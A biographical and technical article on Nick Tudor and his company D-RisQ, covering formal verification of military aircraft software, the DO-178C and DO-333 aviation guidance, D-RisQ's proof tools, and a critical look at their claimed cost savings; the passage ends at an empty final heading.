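# Nick Tudor: from RAF software engineer to chief executive of D-RisQ

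## Military aircraft software: the Royal Air Force and QinetiQ

Nick Tudor is a British engineer and the chief executive of D-RisQ, a company in Malvern, Worcestershire, whose tools prove mathematically that software meets its specification. He spent roughly the first half of his career in the Royal Air Force (RAF), where he advised on aircraft software. He then worked at QinetiQ, which the British government formed in 2001 from most of its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA). He also helped write DO-333, the guidance on using mathematical proof as evidence in civil aviation, and in 2012 he co-founded D-RisQ.

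Tudor's career is of interest mainly for the problem he worked on. Engineers cannot fully test the software that flies an aircraft, and the obvious alternative, proving it correct, was for a long time so slow and so dependent on rare experts that few projects attempted it. Tudor first met this problem as a customer who needed evidence that the software was correct, and he later helped supply that evidence.

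Tudor has a BEng in electrical and electronic engineering and served for 20 years as an RAF engineering officer, according to the biography printed with his 2023 conference talk, *Automatic Software Formal Verification*. In 2000 he gained an MSc in software engineering and became senior software adviser on several aircraft programmes, including the Joint Strike Fighter (the American-led project that produced the F-35), the Eurofighter Typhoon, the Chinook helicopter and the Hawk trainer.

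The biography does not mention QinetiQ, and other evidence dates Tudor's time there only loosely. He places a 2003 experiment in his "RAF days". An author's note in SCSC's *The Safety-Critical Systems Club Newsletter* (2025) describes a full RAF career followed by two decades in high-integrity software, which suggests that he left the service around 2005. He was at QinetiQ by December 2010. The University of Oxford's *Automated Verification and Validation for Defence, Aerospace and Automated Embedded Software*, a study of the practical impact of Oxford's research, lists a report by him from that month among its sources and describes him as a QinetiQ employee, without giving a job title.

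### The limits of testing

Software assurance means producing evidence that a program does what it must and does nothing dangerous. Most of that evidence comes from tests, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the specification. Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical. A single 16-bit input can take 65,536 values, so two of them give about 4.3 billion combinations, which would take about 50 days to test at a thousand tests a second. A third input of the same size would increase that to nearly nine thousand years.

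Even this overstates what testing can do, because it assumes that the output depends only on the present inputs. Control software usually carries values over from one cycle to the next, so the same inputs can produce different outputs depending on what came before, and testers have to consider sequences of inputs. In practice they choose cases that look likely to cause trouble. They find many errors this way, but they cannot show that a dangerous output never occurs.

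A proof is based on the text of the program rather than on sample runs. *ClawZ* (Adams and Clayton, 2005) includes a short procedure in Ada, the programming language of the Typhoon's flight control software. One step stores 1 if the input is greater than 1, and otherwise stores the input. Suppose the specification asks for the smaller of the input and 1. If the input is greater than 1, the smaller number is 1, which is what the program stores. Otherwise the smaller number is the input, and the program stores that. These two cases cover every possible input, so the step always meets the specification.

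Proofs about real aircraft software consist largely of steps as tedious as these, so many that people need a computer to keep track of them. Such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it doesn't protect against a specification that describes the wrong behaviour, or against a broken sensor.

### Model checking with CSP and FDR

Many dangerous faults arise when several components run at once and their messages cross, arrive late or go missing. Engineers look for these faults with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. The model checker relevant to Tudor's career is FDR, from Oxford. It reads models written in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical language that dates from the 1970s.

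CSP describes a component by the events it can take part in, and in what order. Take a thrust reverser, which turns a jet engine's exhaust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A simple safety rule is that it must never deploy in the air:

    GROUND = deploy → GROUND  □  takeoff → AIR
    AIR    = land → GROUND

The arrow means "and then", and the box offers a choice. On the ground, the reverser may deploy or the aircraft may take off. In the air, the only permitted event is a landing. (A realistic rule would have more events in it.)

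The engineer then models the design itself, say a controller and a switch on the landing gear that signals when the wheels leave the runway. FDR compares the two descriptions. In the simplest comparison, the design passes if every sequence of events it can perform is also a sequence that the rule permits:

    traces(DESIGN) ⊆ traces(RULE)

If this holds, the design *refines* the rule. Now suppose the switch's signal can arrive late. The controller may then act on the old value just after take-off, and the design can perform *takeoff, deploy*. The rule does not allow this sequence, so the check fails, and FDR gives the engineer the sequence as a counterexample.

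This comparison is inadequate on its own because a design that does nothing passes it. FDR can therefore also compare *failures*, the events a system may refuse after a given sequence, and *divergences*, where a system runs internally for ever and never responds. FDR stands for Failures-Divergences Refinement.

The main obstacle is the number of combined states. Ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion, and avionics systems are much bigger. Much of Oxford's joint work with the military laboratory in Malvern addressed this problem, for instance by compressing parts of a model before combining them or treating interchangeable components as one case.

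### Checking systems that somebody else built

DERA's Systems Assurance Group in Malvern began working with Bill Roscoe's group at Oxford in the early 1990s, according to the University of Oxford's *Automated verification and validation*. DERA, and later QinetiQ, sponsored doctoral students and research, and used the results in Malvern on Ministry of Defence (MOD) projects. The Malvern group built models of other suppliers' software systems and checked them against safety requirements that it had derived independently.

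In an early case in the late 1990s, the group used FDR to analyse whether the Royal Navy could safely fit the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, into its existing shipboard systems. The analysis relied on an FDR operator named *chase*, which follows a single path through a model's internal steps and ignores the alternatives. This greatly reduces the computation but is valid only where the choice of path makes no difference. The papers on the work, by Colin O'Halloran, Irfan Zakiuddin and others, date from 1998 and 1999, when Tudor was still in the RAF.

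An analyst checking another firm's system doesn't know exactly how it behaves. In an email that Oxford quotes, Tudor wrote that the key was "the exploitation of non-determinism to model uncertainty about claimed system behaviour". If the supplier's documents don't specify whether a data link can lose a message, the analyst writes a model in which the link may deliver the message or lose it, and nothing outside the link decides which. FDR has to examine both cases. If a safety rule holds in both, it holds whichever way the real link behaves.

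If the model refines the rule, and the real system refines the model, then the real system obeys the rule. FDR establishes the first condition by an exhaustive check. The second condition means that the real system never does anything the model leaves out, and no computation on the model can establish that. If the real communication link can also deliver a message twice, and the model omits this, FDR will report success on a system that may be unsafe.

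The analyst can guard against such omissions by making the model more permissive. But a permissive model allows behaviour the real system lacks, so somebody has to investigate alarms about faults that could never happen. The result therefore depends heavily on the analyst's judgement of what to leave unconstrained.

### The Typhoon's avionics

The Typhoon is aerodynamically unstable by design, which makes it agile but means it needs computers to keep it flying. AdaCore, which sells Ada tools, puts the code for the first production tranche at 1.5 million lines.

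The RAF could not operate the aircraft without a Release to Service, by which the MOD's procurement side hands an aircraft over for military use. The Systems Assurance Group modelled the avionics and used FDR to check what the project called Code Level Analysis Objectives. A safety requirement for a whole aircraft is too broad to check software against directly, so engineers break it down into narrower objectives, and the code-level ones link particular software to the original requirement. The group's use of FDR to support the Release to Service recommendation ended in 2010.

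This account comes from an email to Roscoe that Tudor wrote as business director of D-RisQ. Tudor was well placed to know what the group had done, but he had an interest in how the work was presented, because D-RisQ had licensed FDR and was building a business on the same methods. Oxford was also making a case for the value of its own research. The quoted passage does not give the number of objectives the group checked or the number of faults it found.

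Oxford's larger claim, that the MOD could use the Typhoon in place of more vulnerable aircraft because of the direct contribution of CSP and FDR to its airworthiness, is hard to accept as it stands. FlightGlobal's *Typhoon receives formal release to service certificate* reported that QinetiQ spent eight months assessing the aircraft's readiness and presented its recommendations on 30 April. The certificate followed on 13 May. Lord Bach, a defence minister, told the House of Lords in June 2004 that the decision took account of QinetiQ's report "along with all other relevant factors and analysis" (Hansard, 2004). (He dated the report to April 2003, probably a slip for 2004.) The FDR checks were part of the evidence, but it is difficult to say how much weight they carried.

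### Proving the flight control code

The same group did a separate, much better documented job on the Typhoon. The group proved that the Ada code of the flight control computer implemented its design, whereas the other job checked a model of the avionics. The designers had expressed the control laws as diagrams in Simulink, a graphical design tool. The group's own toolset, ClawZ, translated those diagrams into Z, a mathematical specification language. An analyst then matched the wires in the diagrams to variables in the program, and the tools generated a list of statements that, if all true, meant the code was correct.

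A typical 80-line subroutine had 50 to 70 such statements, and the software proved all but one or two without help. Adams and Clayton, who worked in the group, estimate that a subroutine that had once taken about two months of manual effort now took about a day. Every proof, however the tools found it, had to pass through a small core of basic logical rules, so an error elsewhere might cause a proof to fail but could not make a false statement count as proved.

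They also say that the analysis covered whether the code computed the right function, but not overflow, division by zero or whether the program terminates, and that it left out subroutines that did things outside the Simulink design.

Sources differ on how much code the group proved. Adams and Clayton give 35,000 lines for the core control functions, across three successive versions of the computer's software. Tudor (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures (Hoare)*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, wrote that independent proof of all 350,000 lines supported the Release to Service from 2003 to 2007. The two figures may cover different parts of the software, since Tudor included the autopilot, the auto-throttle and "the lot".

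Tudor wrote that the first 18,000 lines took six person-years, but that by the end the group could do all 350,000 in four person-months, which is about 350 times as fast. Derek Jones, a software researcher on the list, called this "completely unbelievable". Tudor replied that it was genuine formal proof, done by highly skilled people with techniques they had tuned to this one problem.

Jones had a point. At the 50 to 80 lines per analyst per day that Adams and Clayton report, 350,000 lines would take about twenty person-years at best. The four months were most likely spent proving a new version of software that the group had already analysed. If so, the figure is better evidence of the effort needed to update a proof than of the effort needed to produce the first one. Tudor had written, along with the figures, that the effort lay in the initial set-up and that in the end nobody had to direct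 a proof by hand.

The proofs revealed errors of varying seriousness in code that Tudor considered among the best in the world. The work stopped when the software was stable and further checking was no longer worth the cost.

### Tudor's own part

Tudor credits O'Halloran and his group with the Typhoon proofs. This agrees with the biography in O'Halloran (2026), *Reducing Time to Market through Formal Methods*, which describes O'Halloran as the leader of the QinetiQ team that developed the tools. Tudor wrote that he used the tools "a bit".

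Tudor claims a narrower contribution for himself. His MSc dissertation in 2000, before the Typhoon proofs began, dealt with the proof technique and how to automate it. By his account, the method accepted a few more lines of code and more proofs, each much easier, so that a machine could do them.

A patent application followed, *Automatic Devlopment of Software Codes* (2004, spelled as published). It has a British priority date of June 2001 and names Nicholas James Tudor as the inventor. Companies House, the British company register, lists a D-RisQ director under the same full name, so this is very probably the same man. DERA's method at the time dealt with control laws, the continuous calculations that move an aircraft's control surfaces. The application extends the idea to software that switches between distinct states. Tools would generate both the program and a mathematical description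 of it from one state diagram, then prove that the two agree. FDR could be used to look for deadlocks. The application reports no trial of the method.

Tudor arranged a trial of a related idea in 2003, while he was still in the RAF. The first round of Typhoon proofs had impressed him, and he wanted to know what would happen if a program wrote the code instead of a person. Over three months, the software's developer and the Malvern group took a few important modules from the original 18,000 lines and regenerated them with an autocoder, which turns a design model directly into source code. After clearing up some misunderstandings, they proved that all the generated code met its specifications. It also passed the tests the developer had written for the handwritten version.

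Speed was the main weakness. Tudor recalled that most modules came well within 10 per cent of the permitted worst-case running time, but a few ran far over the limit, which matters in a computer that has to respond on a fixed cycle. He also recalled considerable savings in effort, though he acknowledged that people interpreted the measurements differently. He was recalling all this fifteen years later and no longer had the papers.

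The group had tuned the Typhoon tools to that one aircraft's software, and its own experts were the users. Tudor thought some of QinetiQ's marketing staff were wrong to believe, in 2010, that the tools would work on any flight control system or engine controller.

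## Writing the aviation guidance on mathematical proof

The Typhoon was a military aircraft, so the MOD could decide for itself what evidence to accept about its software. A company that builds an airliner has to satisfy a civil regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). For software, it usually does this by following DO-178C, which is published jointly by two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, where its number is ED-12C. The previous version, DO-178B, made it hard to offer proof in place of tests. Tudor belonged to the group that wrote DO-333, the supplement that remedied this.

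### How DO-178C works

DO-178C leaves companies to decide how to write their software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes its guidance as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. For example, one objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. A company usually reviews the code to meet this objective and keeps a record of the review as evidence.

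The demands on software depend on how much harm its failure could do. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) summarises the five levels. A failure could be catastrophic at level A and could cause serious injuries at level B. It would significantly reduce safety margins at level C, annoy the crew at level D, and have no effect on safety at level E. Software must meet 71 objectives at level A and none at level E.

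The objectives cover each stage of the software's development. Engineers turn the system requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and then into an architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler translates it into executable object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. At each step, somebody has to check that the result complies with the output of the previous step. Somebody also has to trace every part of the result back to a requirement, because a function that nobody asked for can be as dangerous as a missing one.

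DO-178C also requires testers to check that their testing was thorough enough by measuring *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Suppose a program deploys a thrust reverser if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, every statement must run at least once, and a single test with both conditions true will run the deploy command. At level A, the testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes at least three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

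In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) reported that since DO-178B appeared in 1992, nobody had died because software failed to implement its requirements, but that projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. The safety finding does not cover faults in the requirements, which DO-178C largely takes as given. DO-178C also does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough. NASA later ran a project, Explicate '78, to write down the argument that the document implies.

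### Why DO-178B got in the way of proof

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible "alternative method". Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, pointed out that this left it entirely to applicants to persuade the regulator. Many of the objectives referred explicitly to tests. Structural coverage was particularly difficult because it measures which code ran during testing, and a proof doesn't run any code. So a company could prove a module correct and still have to do much of the testing it had hoped to avoid.

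Airbus went ahead anyway, and on the A380 it replaced some tests of individual program units with what it called unit proof. Engineers wrote the requirements for each function as mathematical conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a tool tried to prove that the code met them. Airbus had to negotiate permission for this with the certification authorities, and Joyce remarked that persuading them was apparently "not a trivial matter".

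Tudor was already working on how to justify replacing a test with a proof. *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards* (Galloway, Paige and colleagues, 2005), on which he was the third of six authors, set out a template for arguing that the replacement is safe. He and his co-authors applied the template to ClawZ, the toolset that the Malvern group had used on the Typhoon's flight control code. Under DO-178B, an applicant who wanted credit for a proof had to construct such an argument alone.

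### The committee and Tudor's part in it

The joint committee that revised DO-178B, known as SC-205 at RTCA and WG-71 at EUROCAE, first met in March 2005. It set up a subgroup on formal methods to deal with complaints that the two bodies had collected from users. One user had written that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. Duncan Brown of Aero Engine Controls and Kelly Hayhurst of NASA chaired the subgroup. The committee approved the subgroup's supplement in 2010, and it came out as DO-333, alongside DO-178C, in December 2011.

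Joyce, who belonged to the subgroup, lists 25 members as of roughly 2006 to 2009, including Joyce and the two chairs. Among them are staff of the FAA, EASA, Airbus and Dassault, and "Nick Tudor, Qinetiq". The list therefore puts Tudor at QinetiQ by 2009 at the latest, a year or more before the report that Oxford cites.

Tudor's conference biography calls him "an active contributor to DO-178C", which is consistent with the list. Neither source says which passages he drafted or what he argued for. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a 2010 paper on the draft by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, thanks all the subgroup's members together. There is good evidence that Tudor took part, but it doesn't connect him to any particular idea in the document.

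Tudor helped explain the new guidance to others. At the University of Cambridge's *Workshop on Theorem Proving in Certification* in 2010, he spoke about how to qualify formal methods tools under DO-178B and DO-178C. The 2014 paper *DO-178C*, by Daniels, Tudor and Hannan, describes why the industry had needed a replacement for DO-178B and what the committee had produced.

### An objective met by proof

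DO-333 lets a company use formal methods for a few objectives or for many. In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work through examples. In the resulting report, *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system, which works out how an aircraft should steer.

One of the three is model checking. The system's five lateral modes hold a roll angle, hold a heading, follow a navigation signal, fly an approach, and go around after an abandoned landing. A high-level requirement is that exactly one mode is active. The design, which serves as the low-level requirements, is a diagram in Stateflow, a graphical tool for systems that switch between states. When heading mode becomes active, the design sends a signal that deactivates the other four modes. When the pilot clears heading mode, the design activates roll mode again.

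The model checker looks for a state with no active mode or with two. If the designer had forgotten to deactivate navigation mode when heading mode starts, the checker would report a sequence in which the aircraft captures a navigation signal, the pilot presses the heading button, and both modes are active. If it finds no sequence leading to either kind of state, the company has evidence for the objective that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones.

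Cofer and Miller did not attempt a complete certification. A successful check of the mode logic does not show that the eventual code matches the diagram, which is a separate objective.

### The conditions on a proof

A company that wants credit for a proof has to show that its notation is precise and unambiguous, with a mathematically defined meaning. It must also justify its claim that the method is *sound*, meaning that it never declares a property true when the property may be false. A sound method can still raise false alarms. Some useful tools are unsound by design. They search for bugs quickly but may miss some, so a clean result from one of them doesn't count as proof.

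The company also has to state and justify its assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can produce. Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous. If one part of a proof assumes that an altitude reading is below 50,000 feet and another assumes that it is above 60,000, no reading can satisfy both, and a proof tool can "prove" anything about the software.

Reviewers must also check that the mathematical version of an English requirement is a *conservative representation* of the original, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the real system. Joyce gives the example of a system that controls electrical power using three inputs, *x*, *y* and *z*. Input *x* turns the power on and *z* turns it off. An analyst who wants a simpler model leaves out *y*. In one such model, the power always stays off after *z* until the next *x*, but in the real system *y*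 can also turn it on.

The analyst could fix the model by letting the power come on at any time, much as the Malvern group had allowed for doubts about other suppliers' systems. The similarity is weak evidence of who wrote this part of DO-333, since the idea was common among specialists in formal methods.

### What replaces coverage, and what still needs testing

Structural coverage helps testers find missing tests, missing requirements and code that has no purpose. As Moy and Ledinot explain, DO-333 replaces it with four activities:

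- The company shows that it has verified each requirement completely, and that every assumption behind the proofs holds.
- It shows that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- It checks that no output in the code depends on an input that the requirements don't mention.
- It looks for code that corresponds to no requirement, using review or some other analysis that is not formal.

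The last of these is partly manual because a tool that found all such code would raise too many false alarms to be useful. The second is also limited, because a tool can detect that nobody specified what happens when a reading is negative, but not that nobody thought of a function the aircraft needs.

The subgroup found no practical way to combine proof and testing when measuring coverage, and concluded that a company had to establish each component's coverage by one or the other. According to Joyce, a company that used any tests to show that a component's code met its requirements also had to do conventional structural coverage for that component, so proving half of it might save very little.

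Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs object code. A company that relies on such a proof has to show that the compiler preserved the proved property. Even then, Brown and colleagues wrote, testing on the real computer would "always remain mandatory" and would be the main way to verify object code. Airbus engineers kept testing how the proved units worked together, along with timing and hardware. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included an Airbus engineer, reported that unit proof still took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made later changes easier to verify.

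### How to present a proof to a regulator

DO-333 did not settle what a company should hand over. Tudor, by then at D-RisQ, addressed this question at a workshop in Cambridge on 9 and 10 December 2013. The University of Cambridge (2013) describes the workshop's aim as a "strawman", a rough draft of a standard that regulators could use to decide how far theorem proving may replace tests. Tudor coordinated the discussion of existing standards and of the "packaging" of results.

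Tudor (2013), in *Standards Relationships*, told the participants that the FAA and EASA now recognised DO-333. He said the objective that the formalisation is correct was crucial and had no equivalent in any other document in the DO-178 family. He reported that there was no specific guidance on how to present results or the case that a method is sound. He thought that qualifying the tool would "probably" help. In his slides, he ended the topic by asking what evidence is suitable, how a company should present it, "and to whom?"

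He also compared aviation with the car industry, whose standard, ISO 26262, recommended formal methods but did not *highly* recommend them. A company that chose them therefore had to justify using them instead of highly recommended techniques.

The question is harder for proofs than for tests. The University of Cambridge's *TPC Workshop Subtopics* says that a regulator can consider hundreds of test cases one by one and see what each has verified. One theorem about the whole program has no separate cases to consider, and a reader who doesn't follow its definitions cannot tell what it establishes.

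Cofer's 2015 talk gives part of an answer. Peer-reviewed papers are the typical evidence that a method is sound. Whether a particular tool applies the method correctly is addressed by *tool qualification*, which a company needs when it relies on a tool's output without checking it. If the worst the tool can do is miss an error, and the company doesn't use its results to skip other work, the company mainly has to test that the tool does what its users need. A tool that generates flight code could put an error into the aircraft, so it has to meet essentially the same objectives as the flight software itself.

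Qualifying a separate tool that checks a code generator's output may be cheaper than qualifying the generator itself. Tudor had arranged a trial along these lines in 2003, when the Malvern group proved that code from an autocoder met its specifications.

### Later committee roles

Tudor's 2023 biography describes him as a member of the Forum for Aeronautical Software. RTCA lists the forum's aims as sharing lessons from the use of DO-178C and related documents, writing papers on particular topics, and recording errors. The forum does not change the guidance, but its management committee can ask RTCA, EUROCAE and the regulators to discuss a revision. RTCA (2024) refers to EUROCAE's decision to combine the forum with a working group, WG-117. The biography predates that document, so it doesn't show whether Tudor is still a member.

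According to the biography, Tudor also contributed to a paper for EASA and the FAA on using DO-178C for unmanned aircraft, and to unnamed "various standards and other working groups". Since 2021 he has been Design Authority Chair of OLTER, an offshore autonomous systems project with funding from the Scottish government. The biography describes this role as independent, though it is on a single project rather than a standards body. The biography is the only evidence for all of these roles, and speakers usually supply such texts themselves.

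## D-RisQ and its verification tools

DO-333 let companies use proof as evidence, but few employed anyone who could produce a proof. In May 2012, core members of the Malvern group founded D-RisQ to turn the group's tools into products for ordinary software engineers.

According to the University of Oxford, the new company licensed FDR and some of QinetiQ's intellectual property, including a tool called ModelWorks. The founding directors risked about £500,000, and the company created nine jobs in an area where high-tech firms had been making people redundant. Colin O'Halloran, who had led the team behind the Typhoon proofs, became chief technology officer.

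Tudor was D-RisQ's business director in 2013 and its chief executive by the time of a 2022 interview. He was also chief executive when the Midlands Engine Investment Fund, a regional fund, invested £360,000 in the company. In *Tech firm accelerates growth with £360,000 investment*, an undated news report, he said the money would help D-RisQ change from a research and development company into a major supplier of tools.

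D-RisQ's early work included a government-funded project in 2013, led by the engineering firm Ricardo, to apply ModelWorks and FDR to car software. *D-RisQ Ltd*, a profile by the trade body ADS Group, mentions the company's selection for the Airbus UK Space Accelerator in 2024. That July, D-RisQ launched its tools as a suite at the Farnborough air show.

### Writing the requirement: System Kapture and Kapture

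An invented example will show what each tool is for. Suppose engineers are designing a charger for an aircraft's lithium-ion battery. Charging such a battery when it is very cold can damage the cells and eventually cause a short circuit. The engineers begin with a system requirement:

    The charger must not charge a battery that is too cold.

System Kapture helps engineers write requirements at this level. An August 2026 notice from Midlands Aerospace, *D-RisQ new automatic software verification capabilities, cutting yet more time/cost*, lists type consistency checks among the tool's new features. Such a check would flag a comparison between a temperature and a true-or-false value.

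The sentence above is still too vague for a programmer. "Too cold" could mean anything, and nobody has decided what should happen if the temperature sensor breaks. Kapture is the tool for software requirements. As D-RisQ's *Kapture* describes it, the author defines each term in a data dictionary and then writes the requirement in a set text format. The result might look like this:

    temp:    whole number from -40 to 85 (degrees C)
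    valid:   true if the sensor reports that it is working
    charge:  on or off

    Whenever valid is false or temp is below 5, charge shall be off.

This version has only one meaning, which a tool can turn into logic:

    (not valid) or (temp < 5)  ⇒  charge = off

Kapture also checks requirements for consistency. If another requirement demanded charging whenever the pilot asked for it, the two would conflict in cold weather.

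In Easy Engineering's 2022 *Interview with D-RisQ*, Tudor said that most companies rely on reviewers to find bad requirements, which makes the process subjective. He also said that 15-year-old interns were using Kapture within half a day. That is good evidence that the tool is easy to operate, but knowing which requirements an aircraft needs is much harder.

### Checking the design: Modelworks

The engineers next draw a design in Simulink and Stateflow. Modelworks (formerly ModelWorks) checks whether the design meets the requirements written in Kapture, as long as the design uses only a subset of the two languages.

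Suppose the designer worries that electrical noise will keep interrupting the charger, and adds a rule: if a reading is invalid, use the last valid one. The design may well pass its tests. The charger turns off when the battery is cold. It also stays off if the sensor is broken from the start, because there is no earlier reading to use. The trouble comes when the sensor fails during charging:

| Cycle | Battery temperature | Sensor reading | valid | charge |
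|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C | 20 °C | true | on |
| 2 | 19 °C | none | false | on |

Cycle 2 breaks the requirement. If the sensor's wire has come loose, the charger will keep using 20 °C while the battery freezes. An analysis of every possible sequence must include this one. Easy Engineering's *D-RisQ*, a later interview with the company, says Modelworks links each problem to the relevant parts of the design and the requirements, so here it should lead the engineer to the rule about the last valid reading.

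Modelworks can't determine whether the design or the requirement is at fault. The engineers might decide that a gap of one second is harmless and relax the requirement. In this example, they delete the rule.

The QinetiQ version of the tool compiled descriptions of systems into CSP, which FDR then checked. In 2011 and 2012 the Malvern group used it on a plug-and-play architecture for weapons, among other systems. Engineers still had to learn the tool's way of describing a system, so D-RisQ wanted to analyse notations they already used, such as Stateflow.

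According to Tudor's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), D-RisQ's checks on designs and source code now rely at least partly on a graph language from the seL4 project, which produced an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness.

### Checking the source code: CLawZ

An autocoder now turns the corrected design into source code in C. The most important line might be:

    charge = request && valid && (temp >= 5);

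Here *request* is true when the aircraft requests charging, and *&&* means "and". CLawZ tries to prove that the code gives the same results as the design for every input. If the autocoder put two steps in the wrong order, the program might test the value of *valid* from the previous cycle, and the charger would stay on for one cycle too long after a sensor failure. CLawZ could not then complete the proof, because the code and the design would give different results in that cycle.

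CLawZ is the commercial successor to the ClawZ toolset that the Malvern group used on the Typhoon. Lemma 1, a small firm that specialises in formal methods, started the original research prototype in 1999. Adams and Clayton reported that the Typhoon analysts spent most of their time matching wires to variables. An autocoder can supply a list of these matches, which is probably a large part of why CLawZ can work automatically, whereas its predecessor needed trained analysts.

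CLawZ compares the code only with the design, not with the original requirement. If the rule about the last valid reading had remained in the design, CLawZ would have proved that the code reproduced it correctly. A customer therefore needs results from both Modelworks and CLawZ to conclude that the code meets the requirement.

The two tools also have to interpret a Simulink diagram the same way. O'Halloran listed the unclear semantics of such models among the main difficulties in this kind of work. If Modelworks and CLawZ interpreted a block differently, each might report success for a different design.

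### Checking the executable: Fever

The step that remains is compilation. Fever is supposed to prove that the executable code does what the source code does.

In the example, the temperature can be negative. A 32-bit processor stores −10 as the same pattern of bits as 4,294,967,286, and the instruction determines whether those bits are treated as a signed or an unsigned number. If the compiler chose the instruction for comparing unsigned numbers, the program would treat a battery at −10 °C as well above 5 °C and charge it, even though the source code was correct.

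In *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives*, O'Halloran and Tudor (2017) described Fever as a proof of concept that D-RisQ had developed with Lemma 1. They used a simple decision-making program in C and a mathematical description, based on work at Cambridge, of the ARM 7 processor's instructions. They aimed to reduce the testing of software for unmanned vehicles by giving companies a route to certification that relied on proof from the requirements down to the executable.

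The release of Fever has slipped repeatedly, and the tool was most likely still unfinished in September 2026, three years after its first planned release. In 2022 Tudor expected it in summer 2023, and the later interview gave late 2023 as the completion date. The abstract of his talk at the seL4 Summit in September 2026 still refers to the "potential" for proving executable code. The August 2026 notice gives new version numbers for System Kapture, Kapture, Modelworks and CLawZ but does not mention Fever. This omission is inconclusive, because the notice is about upgrades and also describes D-RisQ's tools as covering everything up to the executable code.

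### A wrong requirement

Even if every step succeeds, including Fever's, the charger could still start a fire, because the requirement covers a battery that is too cold but not one that is too hot. The design, the source code and the executable would all match the requirement and so share its omission.

Each tool compares one description with another, and a person has to write the first. Kapture can detect an ambiguity or a contradiction, but it only has the information about the battery that the engineers enter. The engineers can reduce the risk of mistaken requirements by writing down properties that the requirements ought to guarantee, such as "the charger never charges a battery outside its maker's limits", and checking whether the requirements guarantee them. This still depends on someone thinking of the property and knowing the limits.

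O'Halloran had seen how serious this kind of mistake can be. He served on the board of inquiry into the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first launch in 1996, and compiled the software parts of its report. The rocket's guidance software came from Ariane 4, and the software's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

A faulty sensor can also cause errors throughout the chain. If a temperature sensor sticks at 20 °C but still reports that it works, correct software will charge a frozen battery. Tudor made this point about drones in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), using the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". He argued that the system's architecture has to guard against bad data, for example with redundant sensors.

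### The steam boiler study

D-RisQ's main public demonstration of its tools is a controller for a steam boiler. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial published the problem in 1996 as an informal description, so that researchers could try different formal methods on it. The controller has to keep the boiler's water level within safe limits, even when some pumps or sensors fail.

*Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues, 2025) uses the boiler as an example of a nuclear control system. Tudor was the third of its eight authors. A team of professional software engineers rewrote Abrial's description as system requirements in structured English. They then produced formal software requirements, a design and source code, and used the tools to verify each automatically. They also explored whether the requirements had the properties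 they wanted. For the executable code, the paper discusses only the potential for a proof.

Although the example is nuclear, the team used the aviation guidance in DO-178C and DO-333 to work out which certification objectives the proofs could satisfy, and with what limitations. Tudor explained in his abstract for the seL4 Summit that they chose this guidance because more people understand it.

The study shows that the tools can take a small but complete problem from requirements to verified source code. It also recorded the hours the team spent on development and verification, but these are hard to interpret without a comparison, and the abstract mentions no second team that built the same controller by conventional methods. Abrial's problem is also a classic exercise with many published solutions, whereas engineers on a real project often have to work out what the system should do as they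 build it.

D-RisQ has relied a good deal on this one study. Tudor announced an extract from it on a mailing list in August 2024 (Tudor 2024, *Accessible Formal Methods*). His 2025 article on drones cites it as the evidence that the tools are highly productive and can greatly reduce costs. He presented it again at the seL4 Summit in September 2026 and added an example of how quickly the team could make a change.

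### How much money the tools save

The most impressive evidence for the savings appears in Oxford's study of its research impact, which cites "independent measurements" that indicated potential savings of 60 to 80 per cent in time and cost, thanks to reduced testing and to automated rework when requirements change. Its source is the QinetiQ report of December 2010, which Tudor wrote for Jaguar Land Rover under a government-funded research programme. Tudor was independent of Oxford, which may be what the university meant, but not of QinetiQ, whose tool he was assessing, and he later helped found the company that sells it.

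The report also covered ModelWorks and the analysis of system architectures, so it can't be evidence for the full set of tools D-RisQ sells now.

Later claims apply similar percentages to different costs. In 2013 D-RisQ aimed to cut the cost of assurance evidence by at least 60 per cent. According to the introduction to the 2022 interview, its tools can cut the cost of developing safety-related software by 80 per cent, a much larger claim because development includes a lot of other work. The figure in the later interview is 50 to 80 per cent, and Future Planet Capital Regional's *D-RisQ*, a profile by the firm that managed the £360,000 investment, repeats this range. None of these sources describes a measurement.

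A saving of 80 per cent on all development costs would be extraordinary. Moy and Ledinot reported that verification can cost up to seven times as much as other development work. Even at that extreme, a company whose other costs stayed the same would have to cut its verification costs by more than nine-tenths to save 80 per cent overall. This would be very hard because DO-333 still requires tests on the real computer.

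Adams and Clayton are more specific, comparing the Typhoon analysts' 50 to 80 lines a day with a typical 10 to 15 for other proof tools. But they worked for QinetiQ, described their evidence on cost as "anecdotal", and were comparing one way of doing proofs with another. No customer or outside researcher appears to have published a comparison of D-RisQ's tools with ordinary testing. The tools may well save a great deal on some projects, but there is no good public evidence of how much.

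### Competitors and AI-written proofs

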